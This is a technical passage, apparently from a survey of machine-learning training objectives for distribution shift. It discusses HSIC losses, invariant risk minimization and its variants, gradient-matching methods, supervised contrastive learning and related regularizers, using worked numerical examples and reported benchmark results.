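Greenfeld and Shalit reported that HSIC outperformed standard losses under covariate shift and achieved the best results then known on a set of microscope images of cells. Yu, Alesiani and colleagues (2021) also tested HSIC in *Measuring Dependence with Matrix-based Entropy Functional*, keeping Greenfeld and Shalit's settings and adding two losses of their own, one based on error entropy and the other on mutual information. They trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and tested it on pictures rotated by up to 20 degrees.

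| Training loss | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, rotated images |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 90.90% | 73.73% |
| HSIC | 91.03% | 76.56% |
| Error entropy | 91.10% | 75.48% |
| Mutual information | 91.17% | 76.79% |

HSIC gained 2.8 points on the rotated images and almost nothing on the originals, which fits a method designed to handle distribution shifts. Yu and colleagues were proposing a rival measure, so they had little reason to favour HSIC. But the comparison doesn't include a network trained with squared error on the same class labels, so some of the gain may come from dropping cross-entropy rather than from coupling the examples.

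Their second test was to predict hourly bike rentals from the weather and the calendar, training on three seasons and testing on the fourth. They added noise to the training labels and averaged the results over ten runs. HSIC performed badly under heavy-tailed Laplace noise, although its original appeal was that it required no assumptions about the noise. Error entropy consistently did better than squared error, and mutual information did best in most cases.

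These networks and data sets are tiny by current standards, and the rankings may not carry over to large pretrained models. Recent papers use HSIC for other purposes. *RI-Loss* (2025) includes it in a loss for time-series forecasting, and *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (2025) uses it to measure dependence between learned features. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) applies it to residuals to test for conditional independence. Earlier, *Revisiting Hilbert-Schmidt Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2021) used HSIC penalties on hidden layers to defend against adversarial examples.

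### When the right model has dependent errors

Noise often varies with the input. For example, the length of a hospital stay is harder to predict for severely ill patients than for those with minor complaints. The correct model then has residuals that depend on the input, and a wrong model may have a lower HSIC.

Suppose there are two equally common inputs, 0 and 1. The labels are 1 or −1 at the first and 3 or −3 at the second, with equal probability, so the best prediction under squared error is zero at both. With kernels of width 1, a model that predicts zero at both has an HSIC of 0.078. A model that predicts 2 more at the second input than at the first has an HSIC of 0.040, because some of its residuals are the same at both inputs. After the intercept correction, this second model predicts −1 and 1, and its expected squared error is 6, compared with 5 for the model that predicts zero.

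The example is extreme because the noise takes only two values at each input. The correct model still has the lowest HSIC, though not zero, when the noise is Gaussian with unequal spread at two inputs. Widening the residual kernel to 5 also restores the correct answer in the example above. But a very wide kernel behaves like a linear one and compares little more than average residuals, so widening it removes much of what distinguishes HSIC from least squares.

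Hidden causes can also make the noise depend on the input. If a surge in demand raises both the price and the sales of a product, the part of sales that price does not explain is still related to price. *Exploiting Independent Instruments* (2022) instead makes the residuals independent of an instrument, a variable such as fuel cost that affects sales only through the price. This recovers the effect of price up to a constant, but it requires finding a valid instrument.

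Classification fits the theory badly because a correct model's residuals usually depend on the input. If a class has probability p at some input, the residual is p − 1 with probability p, and p otherwise, so its distribution changes with p. Suppose one group of patients has a 90% risk and an equally large group has a 50% risk. With a residual kernel of width 0.5, HSIC is lowest when the model predicts about 70% for both groups. With a width of 1, it is lowest when the predicted risks differ by about 42 percentage points, close to the true difference of 40. The problem disappears when the input determines the label, as it nearly does for clear photographs, because a correct classifier's residuals are then all zero. A network that memorises its training labels also has zero residuals on the training data, so it has an HSIC of zero there and satisfies Vapnik's invariants.

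### What a batch can measure

The HSIC estimate is always zero on a batch of one, and small batches make independent variables look dependent. If the diagonal entries of both centred kernel matrices average 0.5, the estimate for independent variables averages about 0.25/(n − 1), which is 0.008 for a batch of 32 and 0.002 for 128. Larger batches reduce this error, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the batch size.

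With images, the loss can also stop depending on the inputs. If the input kernel is narrow, no two images in a batch count as similar, so K is close to the identity matrix and the estimate reduces to (1/n)(1 − the average of Lᵢⱼ). Minimising this maximises the average similarity of the residuals, as minimum error entropy does. This may partly explain why the two losses scored within about a point of each other on the rotated images.

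### Spurious features can pass the test

Requiring residuals to be independent of the inputs does not stop a model from using a spurious feature. Suppose a label y is the sum of a cause c and noise, and a second feature s is y plus further noise, where c and both noise terms are independent Gaussians with variance 1. The best predictor in training is (c + s)/2. Its residuals have variance ½ and are independent of both inputs, so its HSIC is zero. The predictor c has residuals that depend on s, so an HSIC objective penalises it.

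If s later becomes unrelated noise with the same variance, the expected squared error of (c + s)/2 rises from ½ to 2, while that of c stays at 1. The theorem does not cover this change, because the probability of the label given the inputs changes too. Data from a single source does not show that s is unreliable, though comparing labelled environments might.

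## Can comparing environments reveal which patterns will hold elsewhere?

A label with one cause and one spurious feature is easier to analyse when the data come from more than one environment. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, use this example:

x₁ = noise with variance v
y = x₁ + noise with variance v
x₂ = y + noise with variance 1

Here x₁ causes the label y, y causes x₂, and the environments differ in v. A least-squares regression on both features gives x₁ a weight of 1/(1 + v) and x₂ a weight of v/(1 + v). Both weights are 0.5 when v is 1, but they are 0.1 and 0.9 when v is 9. In a regression on x₂ alone, the weight on x₂ changes from 0.67 to 0.95, whereas in a regression on x₁ alone, the weight on x₁ is 1 in both environments.

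The stable weight reflects how x₁ produces y, and this mechanism can stay the same when other parts of the system change. A relation that is the same in every training environment is therefore a better candidate to hold in a new one.

However, a stable model can have higher error. ERM on equal amounts of data from both environments gives weights of 1/6 and 5/6. Its expected squared error is 0.72 in the first environment and 0.94 in the second, while the stable model, which uses x₁ alone, has errors of 1 and 9. The stable model is better only if x₂ behaves differently in a new environment. For example, if a fault fixes x₂ at 100 in an environment where v is 1, the ERM model's error rises to about 6,946, while the stable model's error is still 1.

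Reweighting the environments does not solve the problem, because minimising the loss on any mixture of the two gives x₂ a weight between 0.5 and 0.9. Group DRO does not help either, because the losses are convex and its solution therefore minimises the loss on one of these mixtures.

### Testing every set of variables

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turned this idea into a statistical procedure called invariant causal prediction. For each subset of the input variables, the procedure tests whether one regression fits all environments with the same weights and distribution of residuals. It then returns the variables that appear in every subset that passes.

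Suppose the variance of x₁ is 1 in one environment and 9 in another, and the noise in y and x₂ always has variance 1. The empty set fails because the variance of y rises from 2 to 10. The set containing only x₂ fails because its weight changes from 0.67 to 0.91. The set containing only x₁ passes, and so does the set with both variables, whose weights are both 0.5 in each environment. Only x₁ is in both passing sets, so the procedure returns x₁.

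If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, the result contains only direct causes with probability at least 95%. This is because the set of all direct causes passes its test with at least that probability, and when it passes, the procedure cannot return anything outside it. The guarantee assumes that the differences between environments do not act directly on y. With a single environment, the procedure normally returns nothing, which is appropriate because there is nothing to compare.

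Finding the causes is a different task from finding a reliable predictor. In the example, the model (x₁ + x₂)/2 also passes, and its error of 0.5 is half that of x₁ alone. But if the variance of the noise in x₂ later rises to 9, the model's error rises to 2.5, while the error of x₁ alone stays at 1. Comparing the two training environments could not reveal this, because the noise in x₂ was the same in both.

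Peters and colleagues applied the method to data on yeast in which experimenters had switched off individual genes. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied much more in these experiments than in ordinary observations. The difference was no longer significant given the activity of another gene, YPL273W.

Neural networks need a different approach because twenty variables already have about a million subsets to test, and a single pixel is not a plausible cause of a label. Requiring equal residual distributions is also too strict for the example from Arjovsky and colleagues, where the noise in y has a different variance in each environment. With enough data, the procedure therefore rejects every set, including x₁ alone.

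### One classifier for all environments

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) learns the variables instead of selecting them from a list. A network Φ turns each input into a representation, and a final classifier w turns the representation into a prediction. IRM solves a problem with two levels:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, where w must also minimise Rₑ(·∘Φ) in every environment e

Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. The condition rules out any representation whose best classifier differs between environments. In the first example, it rules out x₂ alone and both features together. An empty representation satisfies the condition but has a higher total loss than x₁ alone.

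This problem is hard to solve because each condition is itself a minimisation. Penalising the distance between w and the best classifier in each environment is a natural shortcut, but the penalty can be very large even when the representation is nearly right. If the representation is x₁ together with 0.01 times x₂, the best classifier at v = 1 gives the second component a weight of 50 to undo the shrinking. The penalty is therefore very large when the representation contains a trace of x₂, and falls to zero only when x₂ is removed completely.

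Arjovsky and colleagues instead fix the final classifier at the number 1, treat the rest of the network as f, and minimise

J = Σₑ [ Rₑ(f) + λ · (dRₑ(w·f)/dw at w = 1)² ]

The derivative shows whether multiplying all predictions by a common factor would lower the loss in that environment. For the ERM model in the example, the best factor is 0.77 when v is 1 and 1.03 when v is 9. The derivatives are 1.11 and −1.11, so the penalty is 2.47λ. The penalty for x₁ alone is zero. The total loss is 1.67 for the ERM model and 10 for x₁ alone, so x₁ has the lower objective once λ exceeds about 3.4.

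This objective couples the examples within each environment, because the square of an average contains products of terms from different examples. To estimate this square without bias, training multiplies the derivatives from two separate batches. For squared error, the derivative is twice the average of f(f − y), so it is also zero for any network that fits all the training labels.

### Coloured digits

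Arjovsky and colleagues tested the practical version on a task they built from MNIST. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped the label at random for 25% of the images. They then coloured each image red or green. The colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. A classifier that uses only colour therefore averages 85% accuracy in training and 10% in the test environment, while a perfect classifier of shapes has 75% accuracy in both.

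| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM, practical version | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |

ERM relied mainly on colour, and IRM came within about six points of a network trained without colour. This shows that the penalty can work, but in favourable conditions, with one spurious feature whose relation to the label differs between the two training environments.

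The choice of λ and other training settings also affects the results. A classifier that uses colour scores well on validation data from the training environments, so choosing settings with that data favours ones that fail in the test. When settings were chosen this way, ERM scored 52.0% and IRM 51.8% on the version of the task in DomainBed, a suite of benchmarks for distribution shift.

The 25% label noise also matters, because it makes shape less informative than colour. Creager (2023), in *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data*, varied the noise level while testing a method that works without environment labels. The method uses the mistakes of an ordinary classifier to divide the data into groups between which the spurious relation differs as much as possible, and treats these groups as environments. With more than 20% label noise, it matched or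 exceeded IRM on the test images. At 10% to 20%, its performance was between those of ERM and IRM, and below 10% it failed, while ERM did well. The method depends on the ordinary classifier having learned the spurious feature.

More recent methods infer the environments from auxiliary information. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes one that learns how much weight to give each example in each of several hypothetical environments. These methods don't need environment labels, but they still need data in which the spurious relation varies.

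### Equal losses

Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed a simpler penalty, the variance of the environments' average losses. Their method, V-REx, adds λ times this variance to the mean loss, as in the earlier example of two hospitals. On the coloured digits, a classifier that uses colour has error rates of 20% and 10% in the two training environments, while a perfect classifier of shapes has 25% in both. If we use these error rates as the losses, the shape classifier has the lower objective when λ exceeds 40.

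Equal losses across training environments can protect against shifts larger than any in training. A fixed model's expected loss is linear in the data distribution, so if one environment is a weighted combination of others, its loss is the same combination of their losses. In the coloured-digit example, colour matches the label 80% of the time in the first training environment, 90% in the second and 10% in the test environment. The test environment equals eight times the first minus seven times the second, because 8 × 80% − 7 × 90% = 10%. The same weights turn the colour classifier's error rates of 20% and 10% into 90%, but leave the shape classifier's 25% unchanged. Group DRO allows only non-negative weights, which exclude this test environment, and it reached only 22.3% accuracy there, compared with 68.7% for V-REx.

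Krueger and colleagues prove that equal losses are enough to recover the causal weights in a linear system if there are three distinct interventions on each input variable. The proof requires the label to be equally predictable in every environment. The regression example doesn't meet this condition, and V-REx gives the wrong answer. A model that uses x₁ alone has losses of 1 and 9, with a variance of 16, whereas one that uses x₂ alone has a loss of 1 in both environments. The x₂ model is the only linear model with equal losses, so a large enough λ leads to a model that uses only the spurious feature. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and report that V-REx did poorly and IRM succeeded when label noise differed between environments.

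V-REx did better than IRM when the distribution of inputs also changed. Krueger and colleagues made versions of the coloured digits in which the environments had different proportions of classes, digits or shades of colour. When these differences were large, none of the 340 settings they tried for IRM beat chance. V-REx beat chance in 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of its trials on the three versions, so it too depended heavily on the settings.

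In *Risk Variance Penalization*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) argued that V-REx lacked theoretical support and proposed a variant that penalises the square root of the variance. This keeps the penalty stronger when the losses are already close. If the difference between two losses shrinks tenfold, the variance falls by a factor of 100, but its square root by only a factor of 10.

### Matching gradients

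Reducing the loss can also require different weight changes in different environments. At the ERM solution of the regression example, the derivative of the loss with respect to the weight on x₂ is 1.33 in one environment and −1.33 in the other. ERM stops there because the average derivative is zero, although neither environment's loss is at its minimum.

A method called Fish rewards agreement between the gradients gₑ of the environments' losses:

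J = mean of Rₑ − γ · average of gₑ·gₑ′ over pairs of environments

This extends the coherence that Chatterjee studied from single examples to whole environments. Fish avoids second derivatives by taking a few ordinary steps on one environment after another and then moving the original weights part of the way towards the result. The reward also grows with the length of the gradients, so γ must be small. In the regression example, J has no minimum once γ exceeds about 0.04, because extreme weights produce long gradients that point in similar directions.

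Fishr compares how much the gradients of individual examples vary. If vₑ is the vector of these variances in environment e, with one entry per weight, and v̄ is its average over environments, then

J = mean of Rₑ + λ · mean of ‖vₑ − v̄‖²

Comparing gradient variances can still distinguish environments when their average gradients are both near zero. Gradients of −1 and 1 in one environment and −3 and 3 in another have the same mean, but their variances are 1 and 9. However, like V-REx, Fishr penalises the causal model when the label noise varies between environments. For the model that uses only x₁, the gradients for the weight on x₁ have variances of 4 and 324.

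The AND-mask changes the update instead of the objective. It updates a weight only if the gradients from enough environments have the same sign. At the ERM solution above, it would block any change to the weight on x₂. But if training starts with all weights at zero, both environments' gradients initially increase that weight. The gradients have the same sign until the weight exceeds one half, so the mask does not remove the spurious feature here.

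### How many environments does IRM need?

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a classification problem in which some features have the same relation to the label in every environment and others, called spurious, do not. Both kinds of feature are Gaussian, and the model has unlimited data from each training environment. If the inputs are a linear mixture of these features, IRM recovers the best invariant predictor when there are more training environments than spurious dimensions. Otherwise, its solution relies on spurious features.

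Spurious features can combine into a feature that looks invariant. Suppose the label is 1 or −1, and two spurious features have means equal to the label times (1, 2) in one environment and (2, 1) in another. Each has noise of variance 1. Their sum has a mean of three times the label in both environments, so it looks invariant. It predicts the label with 98.3% accuracy, while a truly invariant feature with a mean equal to the label and the same noise reaches 84.1%. In a new environment where the means are the label times (−1, −1), the sum's accuracy falls to 7.9%. Adding that environment to the training data solves the problem, because no weighted sum of the two features is then invariant.

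An image may have thousands of spurious dimensions, but few data sets have thousands of environments. For linear models with d-dimensional inputs and a representation of rank r, the guarantee that Arjovsky and colleagues give requires d − r + d/r sufficiently different environments. With 100 dimensions, that means 52 environments for rank 50 and 199 for rank 1. They call the result pessimistic and point out that two or three environments were enough in their experiments. This is a fair reply when the spurious features cannot combine into something stable, but nobody can check that condition from the training environments alone.

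For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a bad solution can be almost optimal under the practical penalty. It behaves like the best invariant predictor on nearly all training inputs and like ERM on nearly all inputs from a sufficiently different environment. If the spurious relations are reversed there, its accuracy is close to zero. This can happen because data with many dimensions occupy very little of the space. For example, Gaussian noise with variance 1 in each of 1,000 dimensions is almost always about 31.6 units from its mean, give or take one or two. A flexible network can ignore the spurious features in these thin regions, where the penalty applies, and use them everywhere else.

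The theorem shows that the penalty does not rule out such a network, but whether training would find it depends on the implicit bias of the training algorithm. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to V-REx and several alternatives, so a different penalty that uses the same information does not avoid the difficulty.

### What the practical penalty misses

The practical penalty also differs from the original two-level problem. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) showed this by reducing the coloured digits to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. Each bit is a copy of the label (1 or −1) that is sometimes flipped. In the paper's main example, shape is flipped 10% of the time in every environment, while colour is flipped 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test environment. The table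 gives half the expected squared error.

| Environment | ERM | Full IRM | Practical condition | Always predicting 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, colour 20% wrong | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Training, colour 25% wrong | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Test, colour 90% wrong | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

Full IRM ignores colour. The practical condition selects a model that does worse than ERM in the test, even with unlimited data and a penalty of exactly zero. This model predicts 0.96 when shape and colour are both 1, which is slightly too high. It predicts 0.29 when shape is 1 and colour is −1, which is too low in both training environments, where the correct average labels are 0.38 and 0.50. The two errors cancel in the derivative, which measures only whether multiplying all the predictions by a common factor would improve them overall.

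More environments of the same kind would not help, because both terms in the derivative change linearly with the fraction of wrong colours, so a model that passes at two fractions passes at all of them. The harm is limited in this example, though, since all three trained models predict the same labels and differ only in confidence. In the version with 25% label noise, the practical condition selects the right model.

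Limited data also make the derivative hard to estimate. In the regression example, the true derivative for x₁ is zero, but an estimate from n examples with v = 9 has a standard deviation of 18/√n. With 100 examples this is 1.8, larger than the derivative of 1.11 that distinguishes the spurious ERM model. With 10,000 examples it is 0.18. Kamath and colleagues call IRM extremely fragile to sampling. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) reports that the penalty could be close to zero for a model that was not invariant when each environment had too little data, even with enough environments.

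### When ERM is enough

If only the distribution of inputs changes, the probability of each label given the input is the same in every environment. The full input is then an invariant representation, so with a flexible model and enough data, ERM and IRM have the same target function. IRM therefore has no advantage to justify estimating its extra penalty.

Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that ERM may work so well on photographs because people usually label a photograph by looking at it, and do so in much the same way wherever it comes from. When an X-ray's label comes from a biopsy, however, the label is not a judgement about the image, and the relation between the two may change with the hospital or the patients.

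Even when the relation changes, IRM may not help. Kamath and colleagues cite an argument by Ahuja and others that IRM can beat ERM only if the inputs from different environments overlap substantially. Otherwise, there are few similar inputs whose labels can be compared. Rosenfeld and colleagues cite a proof that, in a linear setting, ERM is worst-case optimal for environments both within and outside the range of the training environments. Another method could still do better in a particular new environment, as x₁ did when x₂ became stuck at 100.

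### When no single predictor is right

All these methods look for one predictor that suits every environment, but there may be no such predictor. For example, two people can read the same sentence and disagree about whether it is positive. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) proves that in such cases any model given only the input is worse than the best model that is also given information about the environment.

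In the bound, γ is the smallest gap between the probabilities of the two most likely labels, given the input and the information about its source, and ε is the probability that two sources of the same input have different best predictions. The information about the source reduces the lowest possible error rate by at least γε/2. With γ = 0.4 and ε = 0.3, the reduction is at least six percentage points. If one classifier is best in every environment, the reduction is zero, and pooling the data is enough for a flexible model.

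One test used sentences labelled for sentiment by people of different ages and backgrounds. ERM on the pooled data and group DRO both reached 49.1% accuracy, and IRM reached 48.1%. ERM reached 90.5% when the model also received a short profile of the person who labelled each sentence. Another method that used the profiles reached only 54.2%, so this improvement is surprisingly large and needs independent confirmation. On Amazon reviews, adding other reviews by the same person raised accuracy only from 72.2% to 73.4%. On photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, where one classifier should suit every style, a large pretrained image model reached 98.6% with or without a description of the style.

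The method that succeeds in these tests is still ERM, but it uses the environment as an input, whereas IRM uses the environment to decide which patterns to discard. The ERM method works only if the model has useful information about its new environment, and it does not remove a spurious feature whose behaviour changes without warning.

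## What changes when the loss compares examples in pairs?

Few data sets label the environment each example came from, but any classification data set shows which examples share a class. Several training methods use this information to compare examples, usually through their representations. A label then affects the loss on other examples as well as on the example it belongs to.

### The supervised contrastive loss

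The contrastive loss described earlier pushes any two different images in a batch apart, even if both show cats. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, used class labels to prevent this. Each image in turn serves as the anchor. The other images of its class are its positives, and images of other classes are its negatives. The loss for anchor i is

Jᵢ = −(1/|Pᵢ|) Σₚ ln [ exp(zᵢ·zₚ/T) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ·zₐ/T) ]

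where p runs over the set of positives Pᵢ, and a runs over every example in the batch except the anchor. The representations z have length 1, and T was 0.1 in the experiments. Each image enters the batch as two altered copies, so every anchor has at least one positive.

Suppose a batch contains two cats and two dogs, with these products between their representations:

| Anchor | Cat 1 | Cat 2 | Dog 1 | Dog 2 | Loss |
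|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat 1 | – | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Cat 2 | 0.8 | – | 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Dog 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | – | 0.7 | 0.76 |
| Dog 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | – | 0.002 |

Dog 1 has the largest loss because it is as close to a cat as to the other dog. For cat 1, the three exponentials are 2,981, 1,097 and 1, so cat 2 has 73% of the total and dog 1 has 27%. The gradient of cat 1's loss with respect to its own representation is then

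(1/T) [ −0.27 z(cat 2) + 0.27 z(dog 1) + 0.0002 z(dog 2) ]

A gradient step moves cat 1 towards cat 2 and away from dog 1, each with a strength of 2.7. If dog 1 were further away, with a product of 0.2, both strengths would fall below 0.03, even though neither cat had moved. Under cross-entropy, the gradient for cat 1 would depend only on its own prediction and label.

Moving the average over positives inside the logarithm lowered ImageNet accuracy from 78.7% to 67.4%. Suppose an anchor has two positives, with 80% and 10% of the total. With the average outside the logarithm, as above, the loss pulls the anchor towards the distant positive with weight 0.4 and pushes it slightly away from the near one. With the average inside, the loss pulls the anchor towards both, but eight times harder towards the near one, which is already close. Khosla and colleagues also suspected that the structure of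 the gradient explained the difference in accuracy.

### Accuracy, corruption and training budget

After contrastive training, Khosla and colleagues froze the network and trained a linear classifier on its representations with cross-entropy. The table compares the results with their own cross-entropy runs. The CIFAR networks were ResNet-50s. The corruption rows report error on ImageNet-C, a set of test photographs with added noise, blur, weather effects and compression. The error is scaled so that AlexNet scores 100.

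| Test | Cross-entropy | Supervised contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 95.0% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100, accuracy | 75.3% | 76.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, accuracy | 77.6% | 78.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-200, accuracy | 80.9% | 81.4% |
| ImageNet-C, ResNet-50, corruption error | 68.6 | 67.2 |
| ImageNet-C, ResNet-200, corruption error | 52.4 | 50.6 |

The contrastive loss gives consistent but small gains. Cross-entropy with CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, had already reached 78.6% accuracy with a ResNet-50. Relative corruption error, which allows for differences in clean accuracy, also fell from 96.2 to 94.6 for the ResNet-50 and from 69.1 to 66.5 for the ResNet-200, so the better corruption scores do not come only from better clean accuracy. After fine-tuning on twelve other image data sets, the contrastive ResNet-50 had no advantage, averaging 84.3% against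 84.7% for the cross-entropy one.

Using two copies of each image doubles the work per batch, so Khosla and colleagues also tested cross-entropy with more computation. It reached 77.5% accuracy when they doubled its batch size to 12,288, and 77.0% when they trained it for 1,400 epochs, or passes through the data, compared with 350 for the contrastive ResNet-50. Extra computation therefore does not seem to explain the difference in accuracy. But they reported these checks only for clean photographs, and the best optimiser differed between the two losses.

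*A Broad Study on the Transferability of Visual Representations with Contrastive Learning* (2021) found larger gains on harder tests. Adding a self-supervised contrastive term to cross-entropy raised accuracy by 5.2 points on ImageNet-A, which contains photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, and by 4.4 points on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions. All the networks trained on the same clean ImageNet photographs. The self-supervised term alone did not produce these gains, and no contrastive method was best on every measure.

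Isolating the effect of coupling on robustness would require giving both losses the same labels, images and computation, and then measuring performance under distribution shift. *Tradeoffs Between Contrastive and Supervised Learning* (2021) trained two ResNet-18s with the same augmentations, batch size and 200 epochs, but its contrastive loss ignored the class labels, so the networks also learned from different information. Large contrastively pretrained models usually differ from supervised ones in their training data as well. The checks by Khosla and colleagues come close to a matched comparison for clean accuracy, but they used networks that are small by current standards. Whether the coupling itself makes today's large models more robust remains open.

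### What a pair is worth as evidence

A training set of 10,000 examples contains about 50 million pairs, but they are not independent, because each example belongs to 9,999 of them. The average of a fixed function over all distinct pairs is a U-statistic, and a weaker form of Hoeffding's inequality still applies to it. The examples can be divided into 5,000 pairs that share no examples and are therefore independent, and averaging over every such division gives the average over all 50 million pairs. With n examples, a single model and pair losses between 0 and 1, the probability that the average loss differs from its expected value by s or more is therefore at most 2·exp(−ns²). The bound for separate examples was 2·exp(−2ns²).

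With 10,000 examples and s = 0.03, this probability is 0.025%. Treating all the pairs as independent would make it far too small. With one million candidate models and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.03 for a per-example loss and 0.042 for a pair loss. Comparing pairs therefore requires at most twice as many examples for the same guarantee.

When a loss is an average over distinct pairs, a random batch gives an unbiased estimate of it. The contrastive loss instead puts the sum over the batch inside a logarithm, so changing the batch size changes the objective. Suppose an anchor's product with its one positive is 0.8 and its product with each negative is 0.3. With two negatives, the loss is 0.013 and the gradient is close to zero. With 12,000 negatives, the same representation has a loss of 4.4 and a gradient near full strength.

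For a fixed batch size, the expected loss is an average over all possible batches, and the argument about disjoint pairs extends to disjoint batches. But 1.3 million ImageNet photographs make only about 210 disjoint batches of 6,144, so the resulting guarantee is no better than one from 210 independent observations. In practice, Khosla and colleagues found that batches of 2,048 were enough for most purposes. They reached 79.1% with batches of 256 by storing 8,192 earlier representations for comparison.

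### Pulling a class together

A simpler method keeps cross-entropy and penalises only the distances within each class. Belharbi, Hérault and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Networks Regularization Through Class-wise Invariant Representation Learning*, used

J = average cross-entropy + λ · mean over classes of the average of ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²

where the inner average runs over all pairs in a class. If three examples of a class have one-dimensional representations of 1, 2 and 6, the squared distances are 1, 16 and 25, with an average of 14. This is exactly twice their sample variance of 7. The penalty therefore couples examples only through the average representation of each class. With the class averages held fixed, it is an ordinary per-example penalty on the distance from the average.

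Cross-entropy prevents the network from reducing the penalty to zero by mapping every input to the same point, because the network must still separate the classes. However, the network can halve all its representations and double the weights of the final layer, which divides the penalty by four without changing any prediction. A lower penalty therefore does not always mean tighter classes relative to the distance between them.

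Belharbi and colleagues tested the penalty on MNIST with a fully connected network and a small convolutional one. The table gives test error.

| Training examples | Fully connected | With penalty | Convolutional | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.24% | 9.50% | 7.27% | 5.05% |
| 3,000 | 7.17% | 6.24% | 4.02% | 2.85% |
| 5,000 | 5.63% | 5.05% | 2.90% | 2.37% |
| 50,000 | 1.66% | 1.73% | 1.23% | 1.04% |

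The penalty helped most with few training examples. On digits with photographs in the background, it lowered the convolutional network's error from 15.34% to 11.18% with 1,000 examples. It helped only when applied to the last hidden layer. Applying it to either of the first two layers raised the fully connected network's error with 1,000 examples to more than 12%. Early layers respond to strokes and edges that several digits share, so forcing their activations to be identical within a class may remove useful information.

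These results may not carry over to current networks, because the penalty did not help with rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Units like these, with no upper limit on their output, are standard in modern networks. The comparison was also uneven, since the plain networks trained for 2,000 epochs and the penalised ones for 400.

The same idea works without coupling different examples. In *Invariant representation learning for robust deep networks*, Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2018) penalised the distance between the representations of an example and its noisy copy. In speech recognition, adding this penalty to training on noisy copies reduced the character error rate from 83.5% to 58.3% when another voice overlapped the speaker, but increased it from 64.7% to 73.0% for telephone-quality sound.

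### A representation on which every classifier generalises

The within-class penalty favours examples that are close together, but a flexible classifier can separate even very close points. In *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*, Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020) therefore sought a representation on which no classifier from a chosen family can tell apart two examples of the same class. The family might be all linear classifiers, or all networks of a given size.

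Their method measures this with arbitrary labels. Suppose the training set contains four cats. The method marks two of them A and two B at random, and trains an extra classifier to predict the marks from the representations. If all four cats have the same representation, the best this classifier can do is to give each mark a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.69. If it can separate the As from the Bs, its loss can approach zero. The encoder, the part of the network that computes the representations, then minimises

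J = loss on the real labels − β · average loss on the arbitrary labels

where each classifier adapts to the current representation. The effect of moving one cat depends on where the others are, so the examples are coupled.

Dubois and colleagues prove that if the representation is perfect in this sense and also allows the lowest possible loss on the real labels, every ERM solution in the family has the best achievable expected test loss. This is because a classifier that cannot distinguish two cats must make the same prediction for a new cat as for one in the training set, so if it fits the training cat, it also fits the new one.

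The theorem assumes that the input determines the label, so it does not cover tasks such as estimating a patient's risk. It also requires the representation to be perfect on the whole data distribution, which can be checked only on a sample during training. This second requirement assumes most of what has to be learned, because an encoder that maps all cats, including unseen ones, to indistinguishable points and all dogs to a separate set of points can already tell cats from dogs. The theorem therefore leaves open whether the encoder itself generalises.

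A separate result bounds the error in estimating the objective from a sample. In the informal version, one term of the bound is β times the logarithm of the number of classes, however large the sample is. With ten classes and β = 10, this term is 23. The part of the objective that measures whether a classifier can separate examples within a class is also at most this large, so the bound does not usefully constrain it. Dubois and colleagues leave open whether an approximately perfect representation also has a guarantee.

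Their experiments are more encouraging. Among classifiers that fitted the training data, they searched for the one that did worst on the test data. On CIFAR-10, that classifier's test loss was 10.23 with an unregularised encoder, 1.90 with dropout (which randomly switches off units during training) and 1.41 with their method. Assigning equal probability to all ten classes gives a loss of 2.30. In ordinary classification, without this search, their method did slightly worse than dropout.

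They also printed MNIST digits over the photographs. The digits did not help predict the label, and they became harder to read from the representation as β increased. But if every dog in the training set appeared on snow and every cat on grass, a representation that recorded only the background would satisfy both conditions on that distribution. The method therefore cannot remove a spurious feature that predicts the label perfectly in training.

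### Blending pairs of examples

Mixup trains on blends of two examples but does not couple them in the loss. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, presented it as a form of vicinal risk minimisation, which spreads each example's weight over a neighbourhood and averages the loss there. Another form adds slight Gaussian noise to an image and keeps its label. In mixup, an example's neighbourhood is the set of lines joining it to all the others, and the label changes gradually along each line. The mixing proportion is drawn from a Beta(α, α) distribution, which is uniform at α = 1, and mixup approaches ERM as α goes to zero.

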